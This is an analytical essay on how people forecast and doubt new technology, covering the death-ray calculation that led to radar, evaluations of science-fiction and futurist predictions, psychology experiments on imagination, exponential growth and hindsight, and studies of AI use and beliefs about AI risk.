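In Wells's popular earlier novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians burn their enemies with a Heat-Ray focused by a curved mirror. By the 1920s several inventors said they had built something like it. *Strange Horizons* describes Harry Grindell-Matthews, who claimed in 1923 that his ray could stop an engine's ignition. He showed it to journalists but never gave the British military a working model. An American, Edwin Scott, said he had invented such a ray first. In 1934 Nikola Tesla announced a beam that he said would destroy 10,000 aeroplanes from 250 miles away.

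According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the British Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards, and nobody managed it. This was a sensible way to deal with people who claimed to have ray weapons, because the doubter set the terms and an inventor whose ray could really bring down aircraft should have won the money easily.

The idea survived anyway, and a new committee on air defence, chaired by Henry Tizard, took it up in 1935 amid rumours of a German radio weapon, according to *Tracking radar* (Bushell, 2019). The ministry's director of research asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio station near Slough, whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or cause "functional derangement" in its crew. Watson-Watt gave the calculation to his assistant, Arnold Wilkins. According to Purbeck Radar's *Arnold Wilkins*, Watson-Watt's note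 asked only how much power would heat eight pints of water from 98°F to 105°F at five kilometres. Wilkins guessed that the water represented an airman's blood.

Watson-Watt's memorandum, as Radar Pages reports it, estimates the power a beam would need to warm an airman 600 metres away by 2°C in ten minutes. The calculation treats the airman as 75 kilograms of water with one square metre facing the beam.

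- Warming that much water by 2°C takes about 630,000 joules. Spread over 600 seconds, this is about 1,050 watts falling on one square metre.
- A transmitter that radiates equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere. At 600 metres, the sphere has an area of about 4.5 million square metres, so the transmitter needs about 4.7 billion watts.
- An antenna that concentrates the power 160-fold towards the airman reduces this to 30 million watts.

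The middle figure agrees with the 5 billion watts reported in *Precursors to Radar* (Austin, 1999). The BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry, which the researchers soon borrowed, radiated 10,000 watts, so a death ray would have needed 3,000 times as much power even with the focusing antenna. The assumptions also strongly favoured the ray. A bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 50 kilometres in ten minutes, and Watson-Watt pointed out that a metal aircraft would shield its crew. Austin adds that the ray would have endangered its operators more than the pilot.

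When Wilkins reported the result, he mentioned that aircraft might be detectable by radio. Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision* traces the idea to Post Office engineers, who had noticed in 1931–32 that passing aeroplanes disturbed their reception. Watson-Watt told the ministry that detection was a "still difficult, but less unpromising" problem, and Wilkins did another calculation. A bomber with a 25-metre wingspan would act like an antenna tuned to 50-metre radio waves. The waves would drive a small current through the wings, which would then emit waves of their own. With an ordinary broadcasting transmitter about 8.5 kilometres away, the echo at the ground would measure about a tenth of a millivolt per metre, which was strong enough for existing receivers to pick up.

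Detecting an aircraft with radio waves was far more practical than building a death ray because a receiver needs very little power. The echo delivers roughly 40 trillion times less power per square metre than the death ray would have needed to deliver at its target. On 26 February 1935, a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the radio beam from Daventry while three men watched a screen in a field. They saw its echo for about four minutes on each of three passes. By Easter 1939, a chain of twenty radar stations covered England's south and east coasts.

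Fiction deserves little credit for radar. UKSSDC's *1935* explains that the method combined existing research on measuring the height of reflecting layers in the upper atmosphere with research on finding the direction of thunderstorms. German and American engineers were working on radio detection at about the same time. The idea of a death ray did lead British officials to put a question to the right laboratory. It helped that they paid for a calculation instead of dismissing the idea or buying Grindell-Matthews's machine.

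The calculation ruled out only cooking a pilot with the radio equipment of 1935, not every possible ray. Nobody had yet invented the laser, whose light can be focused much more tightly than radio waves. Lasers have since shot down drones.

### Scoring the science-fiction writers

One famous hit and one famous miss are weak evidence of how well science-fiction writers predict the future. In 2022 Arb Research, a consultancy, tried to measure this for the mid-twentieth-century writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work because sceptics about advanced AI had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future. He says he chose the three by looking up the "Big Three" of science fiction, to avoid picking people famous for being right.

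Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and extracted their predictions about technology. It marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). Karnofsky's totals cover predictions with a horizon of at least thirty years. The percentages exclude ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

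| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Share of difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's predictions were good, Clarke's were solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's were bad.

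These percentages are less certain than they look. If we count the ambiguous predictions as failures, Asimov falls to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Scorers can also disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article, and it gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had identified. A hit rate also means little unless we know how easy the predictions were. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure, so one of the two was bound to be right.

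The sample may also still have some selection bias, because writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly were less likely to become one of the Big Three, although all three made plenty of silly predictions.

A bigger problem in judging whether fiction helps is that Arb did not score any fiction. The results show what these men predicted in essays and interviews. Asimov denied having any gift of prophecy. Big Issue retells his favourite proof, a story in which nobody ever climbs Everest, published seven months after Hillary and Tenzing had climbed it. Frederik Pohl, another novelist of that generation, said in Computerwoche's *Sci-Fi Writers and Technology's Future* that no sensible science-fiction writer tries to predict anything.

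The scoring also can't measure non-conception, because it counts only the predictions the writers made, not the inventions they missed. A writer whose predictions all came true could still have overlooked the most important technology of the century. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) has starships, but a character in the twenty-first century has to visit a specialised library in person to look up a star's catalogue number, apparently because Clarke hadn't thought of looking things up from home.

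### What a story leaves out

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argues against using stories as evidence. He says a novelist has to choose a single path through the future and fill it with detail, and can never write "I don't know". To show how strange an honest forecast would look as a story, he invents a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

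Every detail of a story has to be right for the whole story to come true. If a story contains ten independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is under 3%, but the chance that at least half are right is about 95%. Wells's novel was a little like this. It was wrong as a forecast of volcanoes burning in the ruins of Paris, but right that atoms might one day power a terrible weapon.

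Yudkowsky complains that people treat films as historical cases, though he does not think they believe films are prophecies. For example, someone might respond to a proposal to build a very clever AI by saying that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He caught himself making the same mistake in an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of someone fictional.

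He also worries about discussions that start from a specific fictional scenario. Asking whether AI will imprison people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, picks one specific possibility out of an enormous number before anyone has given a reason to consider it. Most of the evidence needed to establish such a specific claim is needed just to single it out from the alternatives. The same objection could be raised against his own example of the Aztec warrior.

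The opposite mistake is to dismiss a claim because it once appeared in a story, as people sometimes do when they say that warnings about AI sound like science fiction. Resemblance to fiction is evidence against a claim only if false claims resemble fiction more often than true ones do, which they may. Suppose, using invented figures, that stories had already described 60% of the new weapons that later worked and 90% of the claimed weapons that never did. The likelihood ratio would be two-thirds, and a weapon with a 10% prior probability of working would fall to about 7%, which justifies only slightly more doubt. A real count would have to include the many forgotten stories as well as the famous ones.

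A weapon's resemblance to fiction matters more when the evidence for it is somebody's word. After *The War of the Worlds*, a fraud or an over-excited inventor who wanted to astonish the newspapers could take the idea of a ray from Wells. Several men in different countries could do the same, so their claims were not necessarily independent, much like those of the messengers who all repeated one man's story. It was therefore reasonable to give such claims less weight because they sounded like Wells. But the resemblance was no reason to discount Wilkins's calculation, which would have come out the same if Wells had never written about Martians.

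### "Superiority"

Clarke's short story "Superiority" (1951) shows how the side with the stranger weapons can lose. The narrator, a captured commander, explains how his side lost a space war it had been winning. A new head of research persuades the high command to stop improving the old weapons and replace them with revolutionary ones. One destroys all matter over a wide area, but the fleet has to be refitted to carry it, and the enemy attacks in the meantime. Another is a battle computer that needs hundreds of skilled technicians. A third hides a ship by distorting the space around it, but the distortion never fully reverses, so after a few uses the ships' parts no longer fit one another. The narrator complains that he was beaten by "the inferior science of our enemies", who kept building large numbers of ordinary ships.

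Every new weapon in the story does roughly what its inventor promised. The commanders are right to believe in the weapons, but they misjudge the effect on the war because they forget to account for the delays, the training and the old weapons they gave up.

The story is also fiction, so it can't show how often this happens. The German V-2 is a real example. It was the most advanced weapon of its kind, and no defence could stop it in flight. Germany fired a little over 3,000 in about seven months, with warheads weighing roughly 3,000 tons in total. On one day in March 1945, British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund.

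## Experiments on imagining, seeing and believing

Readers of Wells's novel could picture an atomic bomb, however inaccurately, decades before anyone built one. Psychologists have tested whether picturing an event makes people think it more likely, and whether failing to picture it makes them think it less likely. If the second effect is strong, it could explain much of the disbelief in new technology, because people would be treating their failure to imagine a technology as evidence that it won't be built.

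### Trying to picture it

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In experiments with 877 people, they found that ease generally went along with real frequency but also led to systematic errors. One experiment is close to imagining something new, because people had to construct examples rather than remember them. They estimated how many committees of two, or of eight, they could form from ten people. The correct answer is 45 for both, since each choice of two members leaves out a different eight, but the median guesses were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Committees of two are easier to think of because they overlap less.

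In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) describes asking 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. But everyone already knew that either man could win, and it is much easier to shift someone's estimate in a close contest than to get them to accept something they have called impossible.

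Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) visited homeowners in Arizona who did not yet have cable television. They described its benefits to some and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47% of those who had imagined using it subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard the description. The effect on real purchases was large, but it may have little to do with belief. Nobody doubted that cable television worked, and imagining using it may simply have made people want it.

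*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) is the closest test of whether people think something is unlikely because it is hard to imagine. Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some were given familiar symptoms, such as muscle aches and headaches, and others were given symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

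Trying to imagine the symptoms therefore lowered the students' estimates when it was difficult. Something similar could happen on the beach in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, where a friend asks the warrior to explain how the strangers might be more dangerous than they look. A listener who tries to picture the answer and fails may end up more sceptical than if nobody had asked. The students were not necessarily being unreasonable, since someone who has never felt anything like a symptom has a little evidence that it is rare among people like him. The experiment also measured only changes in ratings, so it does not show how a person comes to call a true description false.

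Other experiments suggest that the feeling of difficulty is part of the cause. People who had to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall twelve when they had been unassertive. The first group had recalled more evidence of assertiveness, but finding twelve examples was hard. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined studies of this effect and found that the feeling of ease accounted for roughly a third to a half of it. They also found signs that selective publication had made the effect look larger than it is.

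Warning people about the problem may not help much. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how often various causes kill. People overestimated some and underestimated others, partly because some deaths are easier to imagine or remember. They could not avoid these biases even when the researchers told them to. If the same is true of judgments about machines, telling a sceptic to be more imaginative will probably achieve little.

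### Branches missing from a tree

People who try to picture a disease have at least heard of it, but *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied possibilities that never come to mind. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". They estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

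People who saw the whole tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given a total of 39%. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. The second group gave most of that 39% to the causes still shown on the tree.

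The experiment is direct evidence that people give too little probability to a catch-all hypothesis such as "all other problems." Anyone who drives has heard of a faulty ignition and could have thought of it with a moment's effort, even when that branch was missing. People presumably do even worse when nobody has conceived of the missing branch, though the experiment couldn't test that.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible causes of the underestimate: people may not think of the missing problems, they may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to, or they may trust the list to be complete. Trusting the list would be sensible, since whoever draws a diagram of car faults usually includes the common ones. A town listing the weapons its enemies might bring doesn't have that reason to think its list is complete.

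Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was split in two. Splitting branches could therefore exaggerate a danger, just as omitting them hid one. If someone describes five separate ways in which an AI might defeat humanity, together they may seem more probable than the single statement "it finds some way to win", although that statement covers all five and any others nobody has thought of.

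### Doubling

People also misjudge how fast a familiar thing can grow. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people numbers that grew exponentially, meaning that each was the previous one multiplied by the same factor, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Their guesses fell far short. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise the result in a formula. If the true series multiplies by *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by

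*α* × *e*^(*βb*)

where *α* is 1 or slightly more and *β* is usually below 0.2. People therefore take account of less than a fifth of the exponent.

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year and now stands at 16. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 512 in five years. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, a person's intuitive growth factor is 2 to the power 0.2, or about 1.15, so he expects the quantity to grow about 15% a year and reach 32 in five years. That is one doubling instead of five, so the actual figure will be sixteen times his estimate.

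The epidemic of 2020 gave researchers a realistic case. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of a disease there would be after 30 days if there were 974 now and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is 999,253, but the median guess was 15,000. Adding the first day's increase of 253 thirty times would give about 8,600, so the typical guess was much closer to a straight line than to the real curve. When the researchers reworded the question to describe almost the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000, which is seventeen times the first guess but still only a quarter of the correct answer.

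The bias also affects how people remember recent events. Lammers and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

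According to Wagenaar and Timmers, giving people more data does not stop them from underestimating exponential growth. Knowing about the error does not prevent it either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of people who saw growth as a daily percentage expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Reversing the series helps more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found a much smaller error when the numbers shrank instead of growing.

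These are all errors about effect or date. Participants accepted that the disease would spread and that the numbers would rise, so the experiments don't explain why someone would refuse to believe in a new machine. The bias is also unusually easy to avoid, because anyone with a calculator can work out the growth. It matters for technology forecasts mainly when nobody does that calculation, or when people disagree about whether the growth will continue.

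### Rare events

The sceptic on the beach trusts his own experience over what someone tells him. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared these two ways of learning about a rare event. In one of their problems, people chose between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32 points. Some read those odds. Others did not see the odds, but could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who tried the buttons.

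Much of this difference probably came from luck in sampling. People typically pressed about fifteen times in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the 32 points, in which case he can reasonably think the button worthless. Psychologists have argued over whether sampling luck explains the whole difference. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even beyond what their samples would justify. The pattern also appears when people choose repeatedly and see the results. Offered a sure loss of 1 or a one in twenty chance of losing 20, they at first prefer the sure loss, but after a few rounds they switch to the gamble.

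These results partly contradict the idea that people must see a thing before they take it seriously. People who had only read about the rare event gave it more weight, while uneventful experience made others less careful. The readers had no reason to doubt the experimenter, and they resembled Moctezuma, who had never been under fire but took his envoys' description of the cannon seriously. However, the experiment concerns events that the listener accepts as possible. It does not show what happens when the listener thinks the speaker is lying, as the King of Siam did when he was told about ice.

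### Knowing how it ended

These findings are about people looking forward, whereas people who read about past sceptics already know that the sceptics were wrong. Fischhoff (1975) showed that knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been more likely. He gave people an account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. People who were not told the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning. People who were told that the British had won judged that the same account had made this 57% likely. Others were told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among people who were not told the result. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with a larger sample and found the same bias.

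Hindsight can distort a reader's judgment of a famous mistake in the same way. Suppose the evidence available in June 1943 made it only one-third likely that the Germans had a long-range rocket. Lord Cherwell would then have been right to say that it probably did not exist. A reader who knows that V-2s later fell on London, and who is as biased as Fischhoff's subjects, will feel that the evidence made the rocket more likely than not and that Cherwell ignored it. Cherwell's conclusion was false, and he may also have reasoned badly, but the reader's feeling that the truth was obvious is poor evidence of bad reasoning.

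People also tend to underestimate their past doubts once they believe an event has happened. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow. Some time after the visits, they unexpectedly asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A person who once thought a machine impossible may therefore sincerely remember having half expected it. Counting doubters requires statements from the time, because some doubters will not recall their doubts in later interviews. Later readers will also judge the remaining doubters too harshly.

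### Using AI and hearing about it

If disbelief in AI came mainly from never having seen it, using it should make people more impressed and perhaps more alarmed. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested something like this in *Rage Against the Machine?*. In July 2023, they randomly assigned 1,041 working-age British adults to do three office tasks, such as improving an email, with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it did not become more worried about losing their jobs, and they were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. This result shows that a demonstration changes beliefs about the thing demonstrated, in this case an assistant. It does not show that people failed to learn, because less than half an hour with a helpful writing tool is not much evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

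Using AI often leaves people with the wrong idea of how useful it is, too. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In a follow-up with improved tools from late 2025, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain and the programmers who benefited most may have stayed out of the study.

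Using AI for everyday tasks can make people worse at judging whether it saves time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people simple jobs such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. People predicted that a chatbot would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easiest tasks it slowed them down by ten seconds, mostly because typing or pasting a request took longer than doing the work. In a further experiment with 592 people, those required to use the chatbot first were less willing afterwards to agree that working alone was faster. They also chose the chatbot for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had first worked alone. The tasks all took under five minutes and the participants had little at stake, so the results are weak evidence about difficult work.

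In both of these errors, people readily accepted the technology but overestimated what it did. A warrior who thinks killing sticks work only at ten paces instead underestimates what they do.

Two other experiments measured how quickly people revise their opinion of an AI as they watch it succeed and fail. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work through grammar, travel-planning and picture questions beside a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy on each. After each answer, people adjusted their estimate of its accuracy only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. If the evidence justified moving from 50% to 70%, a typical person would stop near 60%. They also carried their opinion from one kind of task to the next, where it might no longer apply. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), some participants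 received figures for how accurate an AI's recommendations were. They estimated its accuracy better than other participants did, but their estimates still fell short of the figures, and the information barely changed how they used its advice.

Slow updating of this kind would make a sceptic late to accept a new ability even when he saw it working. It would also make an enthusiast slow to notice a failure, so it is not a bias towards disbelief in particular.

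Arguments can also change people's minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people did not change their answer. Of the fifteen who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

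The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and some listeners may have felt that the speaker expected a higher number. But the result suggests that newcomers can take a description of an unprecedented danger very seriously without a demonstration. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that short readings did not significantly change the beliefs of people with training or work experience in machine learning. This need not be stubbornness, since an expert who has already heard an argument gets no new evidence from hearing it again and should not change his estimate.

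These experiments measured opinions of current tools or reactions to arguments. None compared people's forecasts of what future AI would be able to do before and after they were shown a surprising system, so the results don't show how much a dramatic demonstration would shift a forecast.

### From students to experts

The students in the disease experiment knew only a few lines of text about the disease, so they had little to go on besides how easily they could picture it. An engineer judging a new machine has measurements, calculations and colleagues who will point out mistakes. Frisch and Peierls could work out a critical mass without picturing an explosion. The effect of imagining therefore probably carries over poorly to experts doing a calculation, and better to experts giving a quick opinion outside their own field, as Newcomb did about flying machines.

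Expertise protects people less from the other errors. Fischhoff and his colleagues showed the tree with missing branches to experienced car mechanics, who increased "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. The cordite specialists of 1943 made a similar mistake when they left liquid fuel off their list of propellants and put nearly all their confidence in the rest. Even people with advanced education in mathematics show exponential growth bias when they rely on intuition. In the programmers' trial, economics specialists predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39% and machine learning specialists predicted 38%, both further from the truth than the programmers' own forecast.

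The fault tree result carries over best of these findings because it held for practitioners working on a problem from their own trade, but it concerns failing to think of a possibility, not disbelieving it. The evidence about disbelief is weaker because none of these experiments required people to decide whether a real but astonishing machine existed after hearing an honest eyewitness describe it. A better test would give engineers a mix of true and false descriptions of unfamiliar devices, explain the mechanisms to only half of the engineers, and count how many true descriptions each group rejected.

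## How technology forecasts have fared and how often progress jumps

Nobody seems to have run such a test on engineers, but old technology forecasts are a rough substitute, because enough time has passed to check them against what happened. Famous forecasts can't be used to measure accuracy, because people chose them for how they turned out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works cite a few successes, while those who think it hopeless cite a few bad failures. The organisation, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, looked into the subject because its grants depend on guesses about the distant future.

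### The stories nobody tells

Sorting technologies by what people expected and what then happened gives four groups.

| | It arrived | It did not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **People believed in it** | Computers in every business | Human hibernation |
| **People doubted it** | The aeroplane, the V-2 | Rain from exploding dynamite, the death ray of the 1920s |

Every story about a foolish doubter belongs in the bottom left cell. Suppose experts dismissed 500 proposed machines and engineers later built ten of them. A writer could fill an impressive chapter with those ten cases, even though the experts were right 98% of the time. The chapter would read the same if the experts had dismissed only twelve machines and been wrong about ten. Telling these situations apart requires a count of the bottom right cell, the machines that experts rejected and nobody ever built, and hardly anyone keeps records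 of those.

Published forecasts mostly fall in the top row of the table, because people who write about the future usually describe what they expect to happen. Checking these forecasts against what happened shows how often people were wrong to expect a technology, but not how often they were wrong to doubt one. *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected, which includes submarines and telephones but also invisibility, levitation and telepathy. The table leaves out technologies that nobody imagined, such as X-rays.

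### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how many had arrived. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

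The forecasts the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps using satellites and "light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. The lowest-rated were human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and an inexpensive ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to a trend already under way by 1967, with computers getting steadily better and cheaper. Falling costs also let more people experiment with the technology, which kept the trend going. Kahn and Wiener could extend that trend when forecasting computing, but they had no comparable trend to extend for hibernation.

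They were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list, and a second list makes a more charitable reading of this difficult. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means a probability between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each of the hundred "very likely" innovations more than 83%.

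It is harder to say whether 45% is a bad score, because nobody asked ordinary engineers in 1967 to judge the same hundred items for comparison. Some items were also too vague to mark, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed most about those.

### Other collections, other rules

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger count, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins took forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 succeeded, or 37%. Mullins could check 32 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and 12 of them succeeded.

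The rule counts early arrivals as failures. If the event predicted for 2000 had happened in 1995, the forecast would have scored the same as if the event had never happened, even though the forecast would have been useful to anyone who acted on it.

Mullins concludes that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time, but her test cannot support this. She tested whether each method was clearly worse than guessing, and treated the lack of proof that it was worse as evidence that it was better. Forecasts made by asking experts succeeded only 17% of the time. Trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured past rate of change, succeeded 49% of the time and would easily have passed a proper test. However, about half of the trend forecasts concerned the growth of towns and rural populations, which is probably easier to predict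 than inventions. Open Philanthropy did not find the 21% figure convincing and warns against drawing major conclusions from the study.

The best score comes from military forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army scored the statements, giving partial credit where a forecast was partly right, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and other information technologies averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons used against targets in plain view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, averaged only 0.50.

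This was an easier test than the other two. A technology counted as available if anyone had demonstrated a finished system, put one on sale or begun using it experimentally. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction. They published the scores two years before 2020. An army can also make some of its forecasts come true by funding the weapons. Kott and Perconti say a "far more profound limitation" is that they did not count technologies that appeared but that no one had forecast.

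| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% right |
| Mullins | 128 long-range technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date | 37% right |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Finished system, sale or experimental use anywhere | 76% average credit |

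The studies' scoring rules differ too much for these figures to show who forecast best. The gap between information technology and everything else is more convincing, because it appears within two of the studies, each of which used the same judges and the same rule for both groups. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though the reason was not clear from the data.

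Kott and Perconti mention one small study that included predictions of what would not happen. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur within thirty years and nine would not. They were right about 13. Five errors are too few to show whether the forecasters were more likely to be wrong when they expected a development or when they doubted it.

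### Fine or terrible?

People who have assessed past forecasts disagree about how good they were. Karnofsky, who commissioned the scoring of the science-fiction writers, calls the record of past futurists "fine". The software engineer Dan Luu, writing in 2022, scored predictions by people on a Wikipedia list of futurists and thought they were terrible. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. The highest score among those with enough clear predictions to assess was Patrick Dixon's 10%.

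Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with getting 86% of his predictions right. Luu checked the list Diamandis cited and found that four of its 59 predictions were right.

Part of the dispute concerns 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about the year 2019. Volunteers graded each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Luu objects that Karnofsky relied on totals of all the grades, even though volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction instead, only three rounded to "true". A reply, *dan luu on futurist predictions*, excluded volunteers who had skipped many predictions and tried several methods. It found three predictions true by Luu's method, six by the median grade and fourteen by the most common grade, or between 3% and 13% of the total. These are all poor results, though Karnofsky points out that Kurzweil's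 predictions for 2009, only ten years ahead, were about evenly split between true and false.

Karnofsky and Luu also mean different things by a good record. Karnofsky accepts that forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks hit rates of 40 to 50% refute the claim that they could not say anything interesting with a reasonable chance of being right. Luu marks predictions strictly as written, so a near miss counts as a miss. An objection in the reply to Luu is that predicting an unlikely event for 2010 when it happens in 2011 is a very different mistake from predicting one for 1965 that never happens. People can also disagree about whether a prediction was right as written. In 1949 Heinlein said that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, and the first satellite went up in 1957. The scorers marked his statement as wrong, which a reader questioned in a comment under Karnofsky's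 post.

Luu's best argument is that Kurzweil's successful predictions were mostly dull, such as that there would be no great economic collapse and that hearing implants would be widely used, while his bold predictions mostly failed. An overall hit rate mixes the two kinds, so a forecaster can score respectably by making safe predictions and still deserve no trust on bold ones. This matters for AI because nobody needs a forecaster's record to believe the safe predictions.

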